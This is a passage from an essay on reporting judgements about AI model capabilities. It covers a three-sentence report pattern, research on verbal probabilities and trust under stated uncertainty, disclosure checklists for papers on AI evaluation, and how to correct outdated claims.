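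That finding concerns forecasters who answered many questions and saw their scores, and it does not show that every precise estimate is justified. The 46% in the bookkeeping example came from three guesses, each of which could easily be ten points off, so "a little under even" describes it just as well. An evaluator can record 46% for scoring and say "between 40% and 50%" when asked. If the inputs were so uncertain that the answer could be anywhere from 15% to 70%, the evaluator should give that range and name the test that would narrow it.

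## Report the judgement without overstating it

An evaluator who has put a probability on a claim still has to report it to other people, who will often repeat a shorter version. In an example invented by Gringras and Salahshoor, "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis" in an abstract becomes "AI fails at clinical diagnosis" in a newspaper that weekend. Each step looks like ordinary shortening, but the newspaper's readers can't tell that the study tested one small model.

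### A sentence pattern

A complete report covers which model, on what task, how well it did, when someone tested it, how sure the writer is of any wider conclusion, and what would change the writer's mind. This usually takes three sentences:

> In [month and year], [model, settings and tools] did [task] correctly in [number] of [number] attempts. There is about a [percentage] chance that [wider claim]. [Result] would change this judgement.

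Because the observation and the judgement are in separate sentences, a reader who distrusts the writer's judgement can still use the observation.

The pattern works on sceptical claims. In 2025 Robert de Neufville, who writes Telling the Future, claimed that the best language models "still can't compete with the best human forecasters" on social and political questions. With Metaculus's results from that spring and an invented probability, the claim becomes:

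A team of professional forecasters beat a team of the best AI forecasters by 20 points per question in Metaculus's tournament in the second quarter of 2025. The professionals are about 90% likely to be better on social and political questions too. A lead of less than five points in a later tournament would change this judgement.

The professionals' lead was 1.25 points the following spring, so readers would have known when to stop relying on the statement.

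A company's version of Kevin Weil's post about the Erdős problems could have read:

> In October 2025, we gave GPT-5 [number] Erdős problems that were listed as open, and it found published solutions to ten of them. We are almost certain that people had already solved these ten. If GPT-5 produced a proof that specialists could not find in the literature, that would be evidence that it can solve open problems itself.

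The blank is for the number of problems OpenAI tried.

The third example is a Dutch headline from November 2026, which translates as "AI now completes 41 percent of real freelance jobs":

> In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 did at least as well as a professional on 41.3% of the 240 freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. On similar projects, its success rate is probably between 35% and 48%. A score outside that range on new projects would change this estimate.

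The range is 41.3% plus or minus about six percentage points (1.96 × √(0.413 × 0.587/240)). It allows only for luck in which projects the researchers included, so it doesn't cover other kinds of work. These details are too long for a headline, but "Claude matched professionals on 41% of 240 test projects" is as short as the original and keeps the model and the test.

### How readers interpret general claims and words like "likely"

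A writer with room for only part of the pattern should keep the model's name and the past tense. *Generics in science communication* (2026) compared past-tense conclusions with generics, which are unqualified general statements such as "language models fail at diagnosis". Participants, both laypeople and experts, thought the generics applied more widely but found the past-tense versions more credible, so a writer who makes a finding sound broader may also make it less convincing. The result about breadth is less certain, because an earlier study of laypeople alone found no difference in how widely the two kinds of statement seemed to apply.

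Words for probability mean different things to different people. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* (2025), mountain users' estimates for "likely" ranged from below 10% to 100%, and ten of 19 professional avalanche forecasters took the word to mean 50% or less. Official definitions differ too. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (2022) lists "likely" as 66–90% at the European Food Safety Authority, 66–100% at the UN's climate panel and 60–90% at NATO.

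Publishing a definition of a word like "likely" doesn't help much unless the definition appears right next to the word. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 people sentences from US intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers meant. On average, people's ranges overlapped with the official ones by 32% when they saw only the words, and by 66% when the numbers followed in brackets, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)". A link to a table of definitions helped much less, as did a note that appeared when people pointed the mouse at the word. In an earlier study that Wintle and colleagues describe, people opened such a table only about one time in eight. An evaluator who uses "likely" should therefore put the number beside it every time, as in "likely (about 75%)".

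### Does admitting uncertainty reduce trust?

The evidence suggests that admitting uncertainty reduces readers' trust, as many scientists and journalists fear, but that the loss is small if the writer gives numbers and larger if the writer is vague. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments and one on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. In the first experiment, some people read only a single figure, such as an estimate that 1,484,000 people in the UK were unemployed. Others also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group instead read that there was some uncertainty and the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". On a seven-point scale, average trust in the figures was 4.52 without any uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the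 vague sentence.

Across the four online experiments, giving a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and had almost no effect on trust in its source. The vague sentence lowered trust in the number by 0.55 and in the source by 0.21. Adding "estimated" or "around" did not lower trust, but readers didn't notice any extra uncertainty. On the BBC's website, readers who saw an unemployment rate of 3.9% with a range of 3.7% to 4.1% thought the figure less certain but did not trust it significantly less.

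*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) found much the same in a survey of 10,519 people in 12 countries about COVID-19. The second experiment included projections of future deaths, and giving a range again did little harm to trust. That matters here because many claims about AI are forecasts. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 studies and found no overall effect on trust in the source, although most used fictitious communicators. People might respond differently to a real company or critic with a known reputation.

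Stating uncertainty does sometimes lower readers' trust. In *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty* (2025), adding a margin of error to a plain-language summary made Norwegian readers trust the information less. The drop among American readers was much smaller and not statistically significant. The reason for the uncertainty may also matter. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) found a small negative effect, 0.12 standard deviations, when writers reported that experts disagreed.

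*Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (2022), a randomised trial about COVID-19 vaccines, found that leaving out uncertainty can backfire when people learn about it later. This is especially likely with confident claims about AI models, because such claims go out of date quickly.

### Reporting rules for researchers

Bowman proposed that researchers who report a model's failure should make clear what kind of model it was, whether it was much less capable than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick that model or a similar one. The rule deliberately covers only failures, because researchers tend to check that a new model can still do what the old one did, but nobody has the same reason to check that it still fails.

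Bowman also asks reviewers to demand as much evidence for negative claims as for positive ones, even when researchers present the negative claims as modesty about their field. Other suggestions would take more work, such as building software that reruns an old analysis on each new model and developing better methods for forecasting what the next models will do.

Gringras and Salahshoor responded to the problems they found in their audit with a longer, 13-item list called VERSIO-AI. Authors who follow it report which model they tested, how they accessed it, when they tested it and what they compared it with. They also report the model's reasoning mode, tools, scaffold and prompts, give the number of runs, and check that their conclusion matches the evidence.

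Three of the items form a minimum called the Core 3: the exact model version, whether reasoning was on, and a "capability frame", which states whether the results are meant to describe the best models, models cheap enough for wide use, or one tier of a company's range. A paper on the small model gpt-5.4-mini would not meet this minimum if it presented its results as describing the best models. Gringras and Salahshoor propose that journals reject papers without these three items before peer review.

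| Rule | What it would have caught | What it would have missed | Cost to authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman's rule | Papers that cited failures from 2017 as if they described current systems; low scores on questions chosen because a model got them wrong | Tests with reasoning switched off; exaggerated successes | A sentence or two, and knowing what the best models can do |
| Core 3 | "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis", based on one small model | The date of the test; how researchers chose the questions | About 500 characters, or two sentences |
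| All 13 items | Missing dates, tools and numbers of runs; conclusions broader than the test | How researchers chose the questions | More record-keeping, and space in the paper or an appendix |

Shojaee and colleagues named their models and described the settings in Apple's experiments, but following these rules would not have revealed that some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible.

Gringras and Salahshoor opened the checklist for comments and expect to change the item on the capability frame, among others. Their paper and the template they wrote for journals differ on which omissions should lead to rejection. The template requires the model version and the test date but not the reasoning mode, while the Core 3 leave out the date. Readers need the version, date and reasoning mode, and adding the date takes only a few characters. The checklist should also include Bowman's question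 about tests designed to trick a model, because none of the 13 item titles covers how researchers chose the questions.

These rules are easy to follow, but they don't give researchers access to better models. A university group that can afford only an old model will still test that one, though it will now report that the model is old. Gringras and Salahshoor suggest that funders pay for access to the best models.

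Requiring disclosure would probably get quick compliance, though some of it would be shallow. Two leading conferences on language technology began requiring a section on limitations in late 2022 and 2023. Thaeprasit, Kehasukcharoen and colleagues (2026), in *What Limits Us?*, used a language model to classify the contents of 16,067 such sections. Fewer than 10% of papers had a limitations section before the rule, nearly 98% did at the first conference to require it, and all did by the end of 2025. The average number of different limitations per section rose from 1.6 in 2020 to 3.0 at a 2025 conference, but the typical section stayed at about 140 words.

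Authors also tended to soften the limitations they admitted. When a limitation was followed by something other than another limitation, it was a plan for future work 40% of the time, compared with 33% if the order had been random. In 90 papers from 2025, the section stated no limitations. Authors have much less freedom to soften or omit a limitation in a required entry such as "reasoning mode: off" than in a section they can fill as they like, which is a good argument for the checklist's specific items.

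### Correcting a claim that is out of date

A good correction quotes the old claim with its date, explains whether it was wrong from the start or became outdated, gives the new judgement, and identifies the reasoning that failed. The last part is the most useful to readers because the writer's other claims may rest on the same reasoning.

De Neufville did most of this in August 2026. He quoted his year-old claim about AI forecasters, said it had probably been true at the time, and wrote that the best AI forecasters were now close to human performance. He had doubted that language models could produce insights near the frontier of human knowledge, but their solutions to open mathematics problems changed his mind. He also came to think that judgement gained from experience matters less in forecasting than he had believed, because a model can research base rates that a person would have to guess.

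He avoided the opposite extreme by comparing the recent tournaments to exhibition matches and noting that AI forecasters still sometimes misapply probability or rely too heavily on their own reasoning. He also disclosed that he works with a company that makes such forecasters. His judgement mainly lacks a number, since "close" is hard to score.

Todd publicly graded a set of his old predictions, most of which had turned out right or too slow. He linked to an archived copy of his 2025 article so readers could check what he wrote. He kept the article's rough figures separate from his formal forecasts, plotted several of those forecasts beside other people's, and noted that his forecast of AI companies' revenue might turn out too high. However, he was grading his own work, and he chose which of the article's statements to count.

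Deleting a claim achieves much less than correcting it. When Weil deleted his post about the Erdős problems, it stopped spreading from his account, but the deletion did not correct it for people who had already read it. Deletion also removes evidence needed to score the speaker's record. It is better to leave the original up with a dated correction at the top, where people who follow an old link will see it. If a post is so misleading that it has to go, the author can replace it with a notice and explain there what the post claimed and why that was wrong.

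### Bold claims, hedged claims and flat ones

One objection is that careful statements lose to bold ones in public debate. People remember "pure fantasy" and "The Illusion of Thinking", and few would repeat a sentence with two percentages in it. The experiments on trust didn't test this, because they measured what people thought of a text they were given, not whether they would have chosen to read or share it.

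A claim can be bold and accurate if the writer makes the main point short and puts the details just below it. The headline on Todd's page is "Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it." That is blunt, and the article supports it for the 18 months it covers. But the page's title, which people see when someone shares the link, is "AI wasn't overhyped". Without "recent", the claim covers the whole history of AI. A bold claim can also be held against the writer later. Marcus's "pure fantasy" was memorable enough that Todd quoted it 15 months later as an example of a bad forecast.

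Too much hedging can mislead readers as badly as too little. Suppose an AI proved the Riemann hypothesis and a computer checked the proof. A writer who then reported that AI "may have made progress" on the problem would leave readers believing it could still be open. And if a writer attaches the same caveats to every result, readers can't tell the solid ones from the doubtful ones.

A narrow claim should be stated without a percentage once a proof settles it. Examples are "AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis" and "nobody can solve this version of River Crossing". That certainty doesn't extend to broader claims, such as "AI will soon prove most open conjectures", which need a date and a probability.

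Even without proof, you can reasonably state a claim flatly if the remaining doubt is too small to change what the reader would do, which depends on who the reader is. An evaluator who is 97% sure that a model can't break into a bank's systems could tell a curious friend that it can't. The bank's security chief needs to know about the remaining 3% risk, because protection is worth buying if the risk is above 2%.
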